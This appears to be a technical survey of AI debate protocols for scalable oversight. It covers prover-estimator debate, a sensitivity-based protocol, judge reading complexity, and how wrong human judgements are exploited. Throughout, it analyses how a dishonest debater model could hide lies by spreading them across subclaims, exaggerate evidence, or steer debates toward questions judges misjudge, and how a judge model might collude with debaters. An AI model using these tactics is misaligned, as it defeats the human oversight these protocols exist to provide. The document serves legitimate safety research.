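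This is online gradient descent, a standard method for making a series of small corrections when each new objective may depend on earlier results. It guarantees that after t corrections, Bob's average loss exceeds the loss from always giving the true answers by at most an amount proportional to 1/√t. But each successful test means that Bob's loss was at least δ higher than the true answers would have given, so the average excess can't fall below δ while tests keep succeeding. The process must therefore stop within a number of corrections proportional to 2^q/δ².

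The finished Bob makes these corrections one after another, calling Alice for each. Excluding the computation for those calls, his size depends on q, δ and the length of the question, but does not grow with the number of weights in Alice's neural network. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* uses a new construction to achieve this, because an earlier method would have made Bob grow with the number of weights.

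Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because step 2 compares Bob with the correct answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain. If the operator had those answers, there would be no need for a debate. The proof therefore shows that a Bob of limited size exists, but training must find him from the rewards alone, which may not be easy. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models under a version of these rules and did not obtain truthful reasoning.

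### Needed for usefulness, not for safety

Theorem 6.1 requires stability only for completeness. Soundness holds no matter how fragile Alice's argument is or how hard its subclaims are, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing from either. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore say that the protocol needs stability for usefulness, not safety. If a true answer has no stable argument, Bob can lower an honest Alice's score, and the training signal for that answer is weak or misleading. The operator loses a useful answer, but Alice still can't earn a high score by lying.

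The paper suggests that developers could therefore tell from Alice's average score whether training had worked. In the three-level example, a score near 1/81 would mean that she answered most questions correctly, and a much lower score would mean that something had gone wrong. This test works only if Bob plays close to his best response. If Bob is poorly trained, a lying Alice can score the same as an honest one, so developers would need separate evidence of how well Bob plays.

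Safety can still come to depend on evidence in one way. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed making fragile arguments stable by replacing each human judgement with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence, a technique John von Neumann used to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. This changes the question the debate settles, because Alice is now rewarded for agreeing with the votes, and the votes match the truth only if the pieces of evidence do not all fail together.

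Suppose each piece of evidence is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, a majority of 101 pieces is practically never wrong. If all 101 rely on the same database, which is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the majority is also wrong 5 per cent of the time. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum note by a newcomer to the field that no specialist had checked, works through this case. It points out that examining the pieces one at a time cannot reveal the problem, because each has the error rate it should have. Even with a correlation of only 0.01 between errors, any number of pieces is no more reliable than 100 independent ones. The arithmetic is standard, and the three designers had already acknowledged that the protocol does not check independence. Someone has to establish it another way, such as by tracing the source of each piece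 of evidence.

### What it costs

Recursion is worth the trouble only if it costs less than checking the whole argument. For the caffeine example, with q = 9, ρ = 3, d = 3 and ε = 0.05, the full argument has 9³ = 729 claims at the bottom. The equilibrium theorem sets η = ε/ρ^(d+1), which is 0.05/81, or about 0.0006. Bob's size is then at most a constant times

9 × 2²⁷ × n × 3² / 0.0006² ≈ 3 × 10¹⁶ × n.

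This is far more than going through 729 claims would take. At ε = 0.05, the theorem guarantees only that Alice answers more than 75 per cent of questions correctly. Raising this to 95 per cent requires ε = 0.01, which makes the bound 25 times larger.

In this example, the bound grows faster than the number of bottom-level claims as arguments get deeper. The number of claims grows as q^d, or 9^d. Because η shrinks with every level and the bound contains 1/η², the bound grows as ρ^(2d), which is also 9^d, multiplied by d². The protocol can gain from deeper arguments only if ρ² is smaller than q.

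If all nine subclaims are true at every split, ρ falls to 1.8 and ρ² to 3.24, so there is eventually a gain. But even if n and the hidden constant are both 1, the gain begins only at 35 levels, when the full argument has more than 10³³ claims at the bottom. Wider splits allow a better ratio of q to ρ², but they make the factor 2^(3q) enormous. This factor arises because Bob keeps a probability for every pattern of answers to the q subclaims.

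These figures are upper bounds from a proof that was not optimised to keep them low. Against the simple obfuscated argument with ten subclaims, Bob needs almost no computation, since he only has to assign each subclaim a probability of 90 per cent. A trained model that is good at judging its own uncertainty might do nearly as well on harder arguments. So the theorem shows that obfuscation does not have to defeat recursive debate, but how much computation Bob would need in practice is still an open question.

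Prover-estimator debate gives a stronger training signal than ordinary recursive debate. If Bob picked subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate with a single hidden flaw, he would reach the flaw in one debate out of 729. In prover-estimator debate, an Alice who always lies scores on average about 1/81 less per debate than an honest one. But the score of a single debate can vary by far more than 1/81, so it might take thousands of debates to see the difference clearly, each using one human judgement.

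### Objections and replies

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. Irving agreed with her comment. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on debate, asked why she was not more impressed. He suggested one possible reason was that a proof that small Bobs exist might be too weak to matter in practice.

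Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge can get soundness by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. She hopes for a protocol that can distinguish arguments where the debaters would notice which branch contained a flaw, if there were one, from arguments where they wouldn't. They would notice in the proof of a primality test, but not in a search for factors. Prover-estimator debate doesn't make this distinction, and gives a low score to a fragile argument of either kind if Bob presses his doubts.

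This objection holds up well. The new rules remove the liar's advantage, which ordinary recursive debate could not do, but they accept an honest argument only if it is stable. How much this restriction matters depends on how many true claims have stable arguments, which the theorems don't establish.

Thomas Kwa asked for an example of a claim without one. Barnes answered that the definition seemed to rule out any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. This was true of the first preprint, where ρ had to be below 1. The corrected version allows such arguments, but Barnes's point still holds in practice. An argument that needs all of its q subclaims has ρ = q, so honest Alice's guaranteed score is 1/q^(d+1), which is smaller than the 1/q^d chance of finding a single flaw at random.

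Pfau offered a harder case, in which the debaters have read a textbook's proof of theorem X, the judge has not, and the question is whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer. Pfau thought it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in this case.

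Irving added that provability matters as much as stability. Without it, Alice could rewrite any problem in terms of polynomials so that a great many independent checks would each bear on the answer. The argument would technically be stable, but no debater could work out the results of the checks.

A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. In the ten-subclaim example, Alice says yes to a false claim and gives up her initial reward of 1/81. She then chooses the false subclaim every time and says that Bob's probability is too high. Bob, who is still guessing, gives it 90 per cent, then 99, then 99.9. When a person judges the claim false, Alice collects almost a full point for exposing a falsehood she had endorsed, far more than the 1/81 she gave up.

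Irving replied that the theory assumes the two debaters have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as copies of one model would. In the proof, Bob can use Alice's strategy directly. Irving thinks Alice should not be able to hide things from Bob if he can also read her reasoning or her context. He accepted that this would fail if Alice were a stronger or very different model. An operator who trains the two separately, so that they diverge, would need to check periodically that Bob still knows what Alice knows.

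Charlie Steiner raised the possibility that people make systematic mistakes, such as rating claims with a negative tone as improbable. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which to pursue, so she could steer every debate to claims on which human answers contradict each other. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the person or for being inconsistent. Irving called this a big issue. He splits the safety of debate into two questions: whether the full argument would give safe results if people judged all of it, allowing for their errors, and whether training with debate leads to one of those results. Systematic bias can make the answer to the first question no.

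## Debate with a test for fragile arguments

Prover-estimator debate gives fragile arguments low scores, but its guarantee against lies holds only on average over many questions. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol that tests for fragility directly and whose guarantee holds for each question. Alice must answer every subclaim she makes. Bob wins immediately if he shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in those answers. Otherwise, he picks one subclaim at random and the debate continues on it.

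### The rules

Before the debate, everyone agrees on a rule for combining the answers to subclaims, such as a majority vote. The operator sets the number of subclaims per split (q), the number of levels (d) and a limit on sensitivity.

1. Alice answers the question yes or no.
2. She splits it into q subclaims and answers each of them. The agreed rule must turn these answers into the answer she is defending, or she loses.
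3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to her answers. This number is ρ. If it exceeds the limit, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with weights that come from the same calculation. Alice must now defend her answer to it.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 until they have gone down d levels. A person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer agrees with the person's.

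In one example, an AI agent has written a social science paper and claims that one of its statistical assumptions is justified. Everyone has agreed to accept this claim if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 answers are false. Without having read any of the papers, Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a false one.

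Now suppose Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption. One false answer would overturn the majority, and Bob would have a one in 50 chance of drawing it. With a limit of 4, he wins by pointing this out, so Alice needs at least 66 supporting papers out of 99.

The split must also be valid. Alice can't pick 99 papers that support her claim out of 500 and decide the question from those alone. Li and colleagues require that people can easily check whether the subclaims settle the main claim, and the agreed rule can reject valid splits that are hard to check.

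### Fractional block sensitivity

In step 3, Bob calculates the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at Alice's answers. This measure comes from query complexity, the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask about its input. According to *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026), Tal and the team of Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan introduced it.

A block is a set of subclaims. It is sensitive if reversing Alice's answers to all of them together reverses the conclusion. With 66 papers in support, any 17 of those papers form a sensitive block, because reversing them leaves 49. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim have a combined weight of at most 1. Then ρ is the largest total weight that anyone can achieve:

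ρ = max Σ w_B, subject to Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks B that contain i, for every subclaim i.

If every weight had to be 0 or 1, the total would be the number of sensitive blocks that fit without overlapping. Three blocks of 17 fit into 66 papers, with 15 left over. Fractional weights make use of the leftover papers too. Spreading equal weight over all possible groups of 17 brings the total to 66/17, or about 3.9.

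These weights also describe the best way to hide a lie. A liar can divide them by ρ so that they add up to 1, then use them as probabilities for choosing which block of answers to falsify. The conclusion is then always wrong, but each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ. A dishonest Bob spread his errors this way in prover-estimator debate, where ρ is the same number.

An honest Bob has the opposite problem of spreading his attention so that no lie can avoid it. He gives each subclaim i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that every sensitive block contains a total weight of at least 1, and he keeps the sum of all the weights as small as possible:

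ρ = min Σ t_i, subject to Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the subclaims i in B, for every sensitive block B.

Both problems are linear programs, which maximise or minimise a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the first as packing blocks and the second as hitting them. The two are duals, so by a standard theorem they have the same optimum. Bob draws subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ.

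He gives each of the 66 papers that Alice counts as support a weight of 1/17, and gives no weight to the other 33. Every sensitive block includes at least 17 of the 66, so its weight is at least 1. The weights sum to 66/17, which matches the total from the first problem, so both solutions are optimal.

| Alice's argument | False answers needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, all 99 in support | 50 | 1.98 |
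| Majority of 99, 66 in support | 17 | 3.88 |
| Majority of 99, 50 in support | 1 | 50 |
| All 99 subclaims must hold | 1 | 99 |

In general, when a conclusion needs all q of its subclaims (an AND), ρ = q. Each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself, so Bob has to give each a weight of 1.

Equal weights are not always best. Suppose the statistical assumption also requires that the agent's data come from the kind of survey the papers studied. Alice now makes 67 positive claims, and a lie about the survey would be enough on its own. If Bob drew claims uniformly, he would have only a 1 in 67 chance of checking the survey. The second linear program gives the survey a weight of 1 and each paper 1/17, so ρ = 83/17, or about 4.9. Bob then checks the survey in about a fifth of debates and one of the papers in the rest. His chance of drawing a lie is 17 in 83 whether Alice lied about the survey or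 about 17 papers.

The first linear program can prevent Bob from making false objections. To support an objection, he can give the judge a list of blocks with their weights, and software can confirm that each block reverses the conclusion, that no subclaim carries too much weight and that the total exceeds the limit. If Alice's argument is within the limit, no such list exists.

The calculation is easy for a majority vote because all supporting papers count equally. An arbitrary rule with 99 subclaims could require considering up to 2⁹⁹ blocks, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Li and colleagues assume that the agreed rule is simple, and this assumption matters for both Bob's running time and the judge's understanding.

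### Why Bob catches a false claim

The proof follows one false answer down the tree. Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong and she has passed both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she answered incorrectly.

B cannot be empty, because the agreed rule turns correct answers to the subclaims into the correct answer to the current claim, and Alice's answers have to produce her wrong one. Replacing her answers in B with the correct ones therefore reverses the conclusion, so B is a sensitive block. The constraint on Bob's weights gives B a total weight of at least 1, while all the subclaims together have at most ρ. Bob therefore draws a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice has to defend another wrong answer at the next level.

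After d levels, the chance that a person sees a wrong answer is at least ρ^(−d), a factor of 1/ρ for each level. If Alice fails a check on the way down, she loses sooner, which only improves Bob's chances.

This argument doesn't depend on how much computing power Alice has or on whether anyone knows where the flaw is. Bob only needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion. He doesn't have to work out which subclaim is false, as he would in ordinary recursive debate.

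With ρ = 4 and three levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in each run. With 99 subclaims per split, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom level. The operator can repeat the debate and reject Alice's answer if she loses even once. Repeating it 293 times gives at least a 99 per cent chance of catching a false claim, and an honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument wins every run.

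This last point assumes that people never misjudge the final claim. If they were wrong 1 per cent of the time, honest Alice would get through 293 runs only about 5 per cent of the time.

The operator has to limit the argument's depth as well as its sensitivity. When Alice defends the claim that RSA-2048 is prime by repeatedly halving the range of possible factors, each split is an AND of two subclaims, so ρ is only 2 and she passes the test every time. But the argument has about 1,024 levels, so Bob has almost no chance of reaching the factor. If Alice were limited to ten levels, she would have to split each range into about 2¹⁰² parts, and she would fail the test at once.

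In a 2025 comment on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes argued that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree yields evidence about who is lying. The proof supports her, because if the sensitivity varies between levels, Bob's chance is at least 1 divided by the product of the sensitivities along the path. An argument with ρ = 50 whose subclaims people can judge directly gives him one chance in 50, which is better than the one in 64 from three levels at ρ = 4. A limit of 4 at every level would reject the first argument and accept the second. An operator could limit the product instead, and the same proof would apply.

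### Human time against machine time

Li and colleagues point out in a footnote that doubly-efficient debate can reduce the number of human judgements for the whole tree to one. Alice's transcript then has to cover every claim in the tree, so the debaters' time is proportional to q^d, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible in most cases.

The two protocols therefore save different resources. For the example with q = 99, d = 3 and ρ = 4, the costs are:

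| | Answers Alice works out | What the judge checks | Human judgements at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript protocol | About 980,000 | One entry and those it relies on | At most 1 |
| Sensitivity protocol, one run | 297 | Three splits | 1 |
| Sensitivity protocol, 293 runs | Up to about 87,000 | Up to 879 splits | 293 |

Bob has to go through the whole transcript in the first protocol, but in the second he only calculates weights and samples at random. The table leaves out any time people spend checking that the splits are valid. If they have to do this in every run, it could easily take longer than the final judgements.

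At six levels, the full tree has almost a trillion claims at the bottom, and writing it out takes a huge amount of computation. The sensitivity protocol then needs about 19,000 runs, each with a human judgement, for the same reliability. This might be acceptable for high-stakes questions, but it is far more than the constant number of judgements that doubly-efficient debate needs in its best cases.

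The saving in machine time also depends on Alice being able to answer subclaims without working through everything below them. By the completeness theorem, her time is O(d(T_D + qT)), where T_D is the time she needs to find a split and T is the time she needs to answer one subclaim. If she can only tell whether a paper is sound by checking all 9,801 claims beneath it, T is large and she saves no time over writing out the transcript.

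### Every single question, against every opponent

If Alice lies only about the one dangerous contract in a thousand, her average score in prover-estimator debate barely changes. In the sensitivity protocol, Bob's chance of at least ρ^(−d) also applies to that contract, and an operator who is particularly worried about it can rerun the debate as often as necessary.

The second improvement is that Bob's instructions are the same whoever he is playing, whereas in prover-estimator debate his strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues conclude that honesty is a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning that each player does best by being honest whatever the other does. They expect this to make training more stable and tractable than in a game where one side must lead, although they report no experiments.

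This is true for Alice when she has a sufficiently stable argument for the right answer, because she then wins with certainty. It is true for Bob only after many repetitions. Picking a subclaim at random guarantees Bob a minimum chance of success, but in a single run he can do better with a good guess. For example, if Alice's lie is always in the seventh subclaim, Bob does better by always picking the seventh than by picking at random.

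The test can also give Alice a reason to exaggerate. Suppose 55 of the 99 papers really support the statistical assumption. That is enough to justify it, but ρ is 55/6, or about 9.2, so honest Alice fails a test with a limit of 4. If she claims 66 papers instead, she passes, and Bob draws one of her 11 false answers only one time in six. In a debate with one level, she therefore wins five runs out of six by exaggerating and none by being honest. The soundness theorem does not rule this out, because it covers only a wrong answer to the main question, and hers is right. Twenty runs would expose her about 97 per cent of the time, but a developer who rewards single runs would be training her to overstate the evidence whenever a true claim has only modest support.

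Bob's part is simple enough that software could play it, without training a second model. The protocol would then be close to an audit by weighted random sampling. Training a model to play Bob would be worthwhile only if it could identify where errors are likely.

### The matching lower bound

Li and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, no protocol can do much better on the same tree. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, anyone who asks m questions about the bottom claims has an advantage of at most m/ρ^d in telling a true main claim from some false one. An advantage of 0 means the verdict is equally likely in both cases.

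The proof uses the weights to hide a lie. Sensitivities multiply from level to level, so a liar can spread false answers across the bottom of the tree while keeping the probability that any given answer is false to at most 1/ρ^d. In the example with 66 of 99 papers at each of three levels, overturning the conclusion takes 17³ = 4,913 false answers among 66³ = 287,496. If the liar chooses which answers to falsify with the checker's m questions in mind, the probability that those questions reach a false answer is at most m/ρ^d. If they reach none, the checker cannot distinguish the true case from the false one. To be right 99 per cent of the time in both cases, the checker must therefore ask at least 58 questions in this example. The protocol's 293 runs are only about five times this minimum.

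This result depends on three assumptions:

- All the bottom questions are different. If 99 subclaims all came down to the same question, one answer would settle everything.
- Human judgement is a black box, so an answer to one question reveals nothing about the answers to others. In practice, a fabricated dataset behind one paper is a reason to look at others by the same team.
- Bob and the judge count as a single checker, and m includes the questions that both of them ask.

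The third assumption explains why the bound is compatible with a protocol that needs only one human judgement. In the transcript protocol, Bob asks about every bottom claim, but in training he only predicts the answers, and a person answers the judge's one question. The bound applies to the total number of questions, so it does not show that people must answer ρ^d of them.

To do better, a protocol would have to drop an assumption. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could adapt the methods behind IP = PSPACE to human judgement, but they leave open whether a milder change to the black-box model would help. They also ask whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power. The proof lets her choose any strategy, but a real model might be unable to find the best place to hide a lie.

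### Are fragile arguments suspicious?

Under these rules, an argument that depends on every one of many steps loses, even if it is correct. Li and colleagues regard this as natural because they think one should be very suspicious of an argument that is highly sensitive to individual pieces of evidence and relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes the same case and adds that Alice needs only one stable argument for a true claim. Since her fragile arguments lose, training should encourage her to look for a stable one.

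Mathematical proof is an obvious test of this view, because a single false step can invalidate a whole proof. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) points out that if each step has a one in 1,000 chance of error, a chain of more than 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Yet mathematicians trust long proofs, and *Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2019) describes practices that make them reliable even though formal derivations are inherently fragile.

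Viteri and DeDeo's explanation is that real proofs are networks in which different lines of reasoning support the same claim. They analysed 48 machine-aided proofs and four human texts, including Euclid's geometry and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In their model of how a reader forms beliefs, average confidence in the final theorem stayed above 90 per cent for every proof, even when each step had a 1 per cent chance of error.

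This helps Alice less than it might seem, because the model describes people's confidence, and people can also be confident in false theorems. They are confident in the steps of an argument partly because its conclusion seems plausible, and a judge trying to decide whether the conclusion is true should not rely on that.

Independent lines of reasoning reduce the risk of error but barely help an argument pass the sensitivity test. If two independent proofs of 350 steps each, either of which would be enough, replace a chain of 700 steps, then at one error per 1,000 steps the chance that the argument fails drops from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. But ρ drops only from 700 to 350, because a liar can still pair any step of one proof with any step of the other. Both values exceed a limit of 4, so Bob wins against both versions.

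Sensitivity by itself is a poor measure of how much to trust an argument. With ρ = 700 and an error rate of one in a million per answer, the conclusion is wrong at most 0.07 per cent of the time, so there is little reason to suspect it. Li and colleagues allow for this when they refer to fuzzy judgement, but step 3 of their protocol uses only ρ. Where the steps are precise, the operator can have proof-checking software check the whole chain and treat the result as a single subclaim.

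Security review is harder to accommodate, because many of its steps do require judgement. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes how reviewers break down a claim about software into subclaims, for example that the code lacks particular weaknesses. If a system has 500 places where an attacker might get in, the claim that it is secure is an AND of 500 subclaims, so ρ = 500. The claim that it is insecure needs only one working attack, so ρ = 1. Alice can easily defend the claim that the system is insecure when it is true, but she cannot defend the claim that it is secure even when all 500 places are safe. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes a similar asymmetry in the security field itself, where observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure.

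Suspicion is reasonable here, since one overlooked weakness is enough to make software insecure. But someone still has to decide whether to release the software, and a rule under which every claim of security loses does not help with that decision. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security claims to mathematical theorems as the philosopher Imre Lakatos saw them, improving as people find counterexamples. On this view, people have reason to trust a claim when serious attempts to break it have failed. How much reason depends on whether the people searching would have found a flaw if there had been one. Barnes wants a debate protocol to distinguish cases where they would have from cases where they would not, but the sensitivity test cannot do this because it ignores what the debaters know.

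How often this matters depends on how many important claims have a robust argument. Barnes and Christiano believed in 2020 that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check by random sampling. Even if they are right, the transcript protocol can still check arguments short enough to write out in full. For long, fragile arguments, the lower bound rules out an efficient alternative as long as human judgement remains a black box.

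## How much the judge must read, and what happens when judgements are wrong

The protocols so far limit how many questions people answer, but the judge also has to read parts of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and four colleagues asked how little reading is enough. They defined the Debate Query Complexity (DQC) of a problem as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to reach the right verdict every time. Despite its name, DQC does not count questions put to people.

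The problem is a function f that maps an n-bit input to yes or no. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no, and they take turns writing bits in a debate of any length. The judge then reads bits from the input or the debate one at a time, and may choose each position based on the bits already read. DQC(f) is the smallest number of bits the judge can read under a protocol in which the debater on the true side can always win.

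### Two ways to read a circuit

The circuit protocol, in which Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob names a faulty one, gives the first bound. If the circuit has s gates, Bob needs log s bits to write the number of one gate (logarithms here are to base 2). The judge reads that number, then Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs. Therefore

DQC(f) ≤ log s + 3.

For a circuit with 2²⁰ gates, the judge reads 23 bits, although Alice has written more than a million.

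The second bound depends on the circuit's depth, the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. Alice doesn't write anything out in advance. The debaters start at the output gate and work back towards the inputs. At an OR gate, Alice picks an input she says is 1, and at an AND gate, Bob picks one he says is 0. Each choice takes one bit. They end at a bit of the original input, and Alice wins if it is 1. The judge reads the choices and that last bit, so DQC(f) ≤ depth + 1. The idea comes from a game that Karchmer and Wigderson devised to study circuit depth.

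The circuit's shape determines which bound is better. A balanced tree of AND gates that checks whether 1,024 marks are all 1 has 1,023 gates and a depth of 10. The judge reads 11 bits by the depth method and 13 by the size method. For a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000, the judge reads 1,001 bits by the depth method and 23 by the size method.

### Logarithmic reading for everything debate can decide

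The main theorem in *Debate is efficient with your time* covers far harder problems:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

PSPACE/poly is PSPACE in which the computer also receives an advice string of polynomial length. The string must be the same for all inputs of a given length.

The proof that these problems need little reading starts with the 2018 debate for PSPACE, where the judge runs a polynomial-time computation on everything the debaters said. Alice now writes out that computation as well, gate by gate, and Bob can name a faulty gate. If the computation takes m gates, the judge reads log m + 3 bits. Since m is at most a fixed power of n, log m is at most a constant times log n.

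For the converse, suppose the judge reads only a constant times log n bits. Each bit can be 0 or 1, so the judge's reading can go in only polynomially many ways. A table of polynomial size can list them all and serve as the advice string. The debaters can skip every round the judge would never read, so the debate is short enough for a computer with polynomial memory to work out who wins.

The paper says that inputs of a million bits need "only around 20 queries" however complex the problem is. But 20 is the logarithm of a million and leaves out the constant factor in O(log n). If the original judge's computation took n³ gates, the new judge would read 63 bits, which is still very few for such hard problems.

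If every one of the n input bits can affect the answer, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits in any protocol. Across all possible debates, a judge who reads ℓ bits in each can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 different positions. Flipping an input bit outside those positions doesn't change the game, so the same debater wins even when the right answer has changed. With a million input bits, the judge must read at least 20.

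Randomness barely reduces how much the judge must read. A judge who chooses positions at random and may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits of a debate about an n-bit input, or 17 bits when the input is a million bits long. If a random judge reads q bits of a debate in which each side writes k bits, there is a protocol without randomness in which the judge reads at most about q + log(2k + n) + 10 bits.

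Proving that a particular problem requires the judge to read much more than log n bits would be a breakthrough in circuit complexity. Suppose someone showed that a problem in P has a DQC of at least log n + 6. By the first bound, log n + 6 ≤ log s + 3, so every circuit for the problem would need at least 8n gates. According to the paper, the best lower bound proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about 5n. So either the judge needs to read very little for every efficiently computable problem, or DQC offers a new route to circuit lower bounds.

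### What the count leaves out

The debaters in this model have unlimited compute, and the paper leaves open what happens when they don't. Part of the answer follows from the proofs, since an honest debater in both circuit protocols only has to evaluate the circuit. Debaters with limited compute can therefore play if the circuit is small enough for them to evaluate. They cannot play the honest side for all of PSPACE, for the same reason as in the 2018 debate model.

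The number of bits a judge reads is also a poor measure of human effort. In the example, 20 of the 23 bits are an address that software can follow, and software can check the gate as well. When a step requires human judgement, the judge has to read the whole question. If the question is 2,000 bits long, the address adds only 1 per cent to the reading. A lawyer might need three minutes or three days to answer such a question, and DQC treats both cases alike. Its definition has no human-judgement oracle, and the paper lists adding one as an open problem.

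The model also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake about what it reads. People make mistakes, and in a protocol where they answer only one question, a single mistake can make the outcome wrong.

### Where wrong judgements come from

Some disagreement between people is random, and the sampling protocol deals with it by asking many of them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to argue that a model trained by debate is safe. They expect random errors to cancel out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones.

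An error is systematic when most people give the same wrong answer. If lawyers tend to misread a clause with a double negative, asking a thousand of them only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Longer discussion may not help either. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), panels of AI judges watched debates after some judges had been given a false belief. Those judges became 1.7 to 12.6 percentage points less accurate during the debate, while judges with a well-founded belief became 4.0 to 7.9 points more accurate.

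A judge's systematic errors are more dangerous in debate because the debaters influence which question reaches the judge. A judge who is right about 99.9 per cent of ordinary questions may be wrong about most of the questions in debates if one side gains by steering towards the ones the judge gets wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) similarly argues that when AI agents do safety research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. It also argues that agents are likely to make errors unlike human ones, which reviewers have had no practice in spotting.

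Debaters can also be wrong about the judge. A debater who knows the law well may still mispredict the lawyers.

### One bad judgement in the transcript protocol

Suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses, all of them sound, and the program M accepts it only if a lawyer would accept every clause. Clause 731 contains the double negative, so lawyers wrongly reject it. Alice writes "accepted" on every line. Bob names line 731, the judge shows that clause to a lawyer, who rejects it, and Alice loses regardless of her other 9,999 lines.

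The protocol has worked correctly by the formal definition, which takes people's answers as the standard. The fault is in M, which lets one mistake decide the result.

But a wrong judgement can also decide the debate when it would not have changed M's output. Suppose 66 of the 99 papers in the majority vote support the conclusion, and people wrongly consider one of them, paper 12, unsound. The conclusion would still stand with 65 papers. But if Alice truthfully records paper 12 as sound, Bob names that line and wins. To be safe, she has to record the mistaken answer that people would give. The transcript protocol therefore rewards Alice for predicting the judge, which is the same as telling the truth only where the judge is right.

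Long arguments give a dishonest Bob many chances to exploit a misjudgement. If lawyers misjudge one clause in 1,000, independently of each other, he will find at least one misjudged clause in all but about one in 22,000 contracts of this length. A dishonest Alice defending someone else's contract with a single bad clause has a much smaller chance of success, because lawyers would have to misjudge that particular clause. But if she drafts the contract herself, she can try thousands of wordings until she finds one that hides the problem from them.

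A designer can reduce the damage by requiring Bob to list enough wrong lines to change M's output, rather than just one. The judge would check them all. In the example with 66 papers, Bob would have to list 17, so he could no longer win with paper 12 alone, and Alice could make a few honest mistakes without losing. But this would take 17 human judgements instead of one. The change doesn't help with a contract in which every clause must hold, because one wrong line is already enough to change the output.

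Having software pick subclaims at random also gives some protection against wrong judgements. In the sensitivity protocol of Li and colleagues, if people misjudge 1 per cent of the final claims, an honest Alice loses only about one run in a hundred when software picks. A trained Bob who picked the subclaims himself could steer her towards the misjudged ones far more often. Random selection does not stop Alice from writing subclaims that exploit people's biases, however.

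### Debaters who misread the judge

A sincere Alice can lose the debate by mispredicting a single human judgement, just as she can by making any other mistake in her transcript. If Bob mispredicts, he may use his only objection on a line that people accept, leaving a real flaw elsewhere unchallenged.

Training should make these predictions more accurate, but it may also teach debaters to withhold correct objections that people would reject. Suppose Bob correctly sees that clause 212 exposes the client to a huge liability, but most lawyers would approve the clause. Every time he objects, he loses, so he learns not to object. After training, a user who relies on Alice's draft because Bob raised no objection would never hear of the liability. The theory requires debaters who know very accurately what people would say, and a dishonest debater with that knowledge also knows where people go wrong.

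Replacing the human judge with a model to save time adds another source of error. Buhl and colleagues say a developer must then argue separately that people's systematic errors about the world are limited and that the model's systematic errors about people's judgements are limited. If people are wrong on 2 per cent of questions and the model departs from their answers on 3 per cent, its verdicts could be wrong on up to 5 per cent. Buhl and colleagues worry most about a judge model that deliberately misrepresents human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the debaters.

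### What researchers have proposed

In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues listed both problems as open. They asked whether the theorems would still hold if the debaters had only an approximately correct oracle. They also suggested two models of error for the judge. In one, the oracle may be wrong on any set of questions up to a limited size. In the other, it is wrong on a random set of questions, but its answers to those can be arbitrary.

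The two models require different defences. If chance picks the bad questions and 5 per cent of them are bad, the designer can put each question in three different wordings and take the majority answer. If the wordings fail independently, the result is wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time. If the bad subset can be any set of questions, it may include all three wordings, as it would if the mistake came from a misconception rather than from how the question was phrased.

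Chen and colleagues have since worked with computations whose output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. They argue that any computation based on human judgement should have this property, since people make mistakes anyway. But their proofs protect against false answers from the model, and still assume that when the judge checks an answer with a person, the person's reply is correct.

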